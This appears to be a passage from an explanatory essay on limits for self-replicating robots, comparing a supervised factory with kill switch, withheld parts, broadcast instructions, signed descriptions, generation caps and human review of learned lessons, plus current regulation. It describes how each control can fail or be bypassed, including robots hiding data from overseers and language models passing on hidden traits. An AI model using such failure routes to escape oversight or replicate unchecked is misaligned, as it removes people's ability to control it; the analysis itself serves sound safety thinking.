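Eiben and colleagues are mainly concerned with keeping such robots under control. They worry that the robots could multiply until they strip an area of resources, like locusts, or do their assigned task in harmful ways, such as dismantling houses for the stone. They also worry that robots could become so much more capable than people that they end up arranging people's lives. Robots would need only an animal's intelligence to pose the first two dangers.

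Engineers and researchers have proposed several limits. Each controls some of what a lineage passes on and leaves the rest alone:

| Limit | Number of robots | Design of the body | Learned knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised factory | Controlled | Controlled | Checked only when a robot is built |
| Withheld vitamins | Controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Broadcast instructions | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled only if robots can't teach one another |
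| Sealed description | Not controlled | Controlled | Controlled only if stored in the description |
| Cap on generations | Loosely controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Human approval of write-back | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled |

Eiben and colleagues would allow robots to reproduce only in one center, or a few. The staff could count the robots, set a daily quota, examine each new description before building from it, and test each new robot before releasing it. They could also stop all reproduction with a "kill switch". This is probably the strongest of the limits, because people would again decide which robots reproduce, as breeders do.

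Robots might still find a way to reproduce elsewhere, though Eiben and colleagues think this very unlikely. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing data about what they do, and suggest fitting each one with a recorder like those on aircraft. Staff might also grow fond of robots that happened to have big eyes or appealing movements, and give them extra energy or permission to reproduce. Selection would then favor traits that people find lovable.

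The switch stops the production of new robots but not the robots already at work. A single center is also poorly suited to some of the uses that make self-replicating robots attractive. Eiben and colleagues mention very deep mines and other planets, where robots would have to adapt without direct human oversight. A factory on Mars could have a switch, but a signal from Earth would take 3 to 22 minutes to reach it.

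**Withheld vitamins.** Whoever supplies the chips and motors can stop the population from growing by refusing to supply more. Eiben and colleagues propose controlling an ingredient in this way as a backup for the factory. This would work best if the ingredient had only one source and no other use. But ordinary chips and motors are in millions of cars and washing machines, and a supplier paid for each kit has a good reason to keep sending them.

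Robots can also salvage parts. Suppose 10% of the desert robots wear out each year and half of their kits can be reused. If the supplier stopped supplying kits, the population would shrink by only 5% a year and take more than 13 years to halve. Every improvement in closure weakens the limit, which would fail altogether if the robots learned to make the missing parts.

Ralph Merkle proposed that replicating machines should not carry a description of themselves. A central transmitter would instead broadcast each instruction as they needed it, and they would stop building as soon as the broadcast stopped. A robot that moved out of range would be like von Neumann's constructor without its tape, able to build but without instructions.

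Broadcasting instructions suits very simple machines that can't store much. A desert robot needs a large memory for its work, and a 125-gigabyte description would fit in it easily. At one gigabit per second, the robot could record the whole description in about 17 minutes. If the instructions were sent slowly, it would still have all of them by the time it had built its first successor. A broadcast also gives great power to whoever controls the transmitter, including anyone who breaks into it.

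**Sealed descriptions.** Designers could encrypt the description so that changing even one bit turned it into nonsense, or add a digital signature that only they could produce. A signature is stronger than a checksum because a robot that altered its description could calculate a new checksum but couldn't forge the signature.

The seal protects only the description, so if robots keep what they learn in separate files, their behavior can evolve while every body remains exactly as designed. The part that checks the signature could also break, and the robot would then accept any description. Freitas and Merkle's advice to spread such controls through the whole machine would help against accidents, but less against an owner who wanted to remove them. Sealing also preserves the founder's mistakes until someone with the key corrects them.

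Designers could cap the number of generations by giving each robot a counter set one lower than its parent's and preventing any robot whose counter is at zero from building more. This limits the number of robots only if each can also make just a few copies. If every robot makes seven, a founder and three generations of descendants total 400 robots. With ten generations, the total is about 330 million.

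A lineage whose replication counter failed to count down would have a large advantage, because it would keep growing after all the others had reached zero. Human cells have a similar limit on how many times they can divide, and most cancers bypass it.

People could let robots learn freely but approve each lesson before successors receive it, which would stop bad habits from being inherited. A written lesson such as "grip old clamps with 25 newtons" is easy to check, but a change to three billion weights is not. Language models have also passed on some traits through data in which those traits were invisible.

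The work of reviewing lessons would grow with the population. If 1,000 robots each submit one lesson a week and a reviewer can check 100 a week, the farm needs ten reviewers. After the population doubles ten times, it needs 10,240. The owner would probably have an AI system do most of the checking, and people would then have to decide how far to trust that system.

Several limits together should be much safer than any one of them, as long as they fail for different reasons. A supervised factory, a controlled ingredient and human approval of lessons would limit the robots' numbers, their bodies and the knowledge they inherit. But an owner in a hurry could weaken all three for the same reason. Hendrycks expects people to remove oversight in the name of efficiency after months or years without a problem. An owner would only have to approve a second factory, then a larger stock of kits, then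 automatic acceptance of routine lessons, and each decision might look sensible at the time.

Limits on reproduction would not stop existing robots from doing harm. The robots in the play *R.U.R.* could not reproduce, but they killed nearly everyone.

### What the law covers

Recent proposals for regulation are mostly about software. According to Szathmáry's institute, he and his colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators can't enforce this until they have a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around an AI model as well as the model's own abilities.

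Some of the measurements would be fairly simple for robots. An inspector could find out what share of its own parts a population makes, how many generations it has gone through without a person approving a design, and whether its robots can pass on lessons that nobody has checked. A population that scored high on all three would be close to Boudry and Friederich's definition of feral.

Existing rules and proposals only partly address self-replicating robots. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible risks of general-purpose AI, but this refers to software. In the same year, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That rule would apply to a robot loading its controller into a successor, but the scientists'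 statement has no legal force. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, addressed physical machines in its nanotechnology guidelines, published around 2000. It advised that replicators should not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, but these guidelines are not legally binding either.

It is unclear whether any law adopted in 2025 or 2026 restricts physical self-replication as such. The owner of the desert farm would probably face ordinary rules on machinery, product safety and liability, which generally cover whether each machine is safe and who pays if it causes damage. Every robot in a population could meet those rules without anyone being responsible for deciding how many robots there should be.
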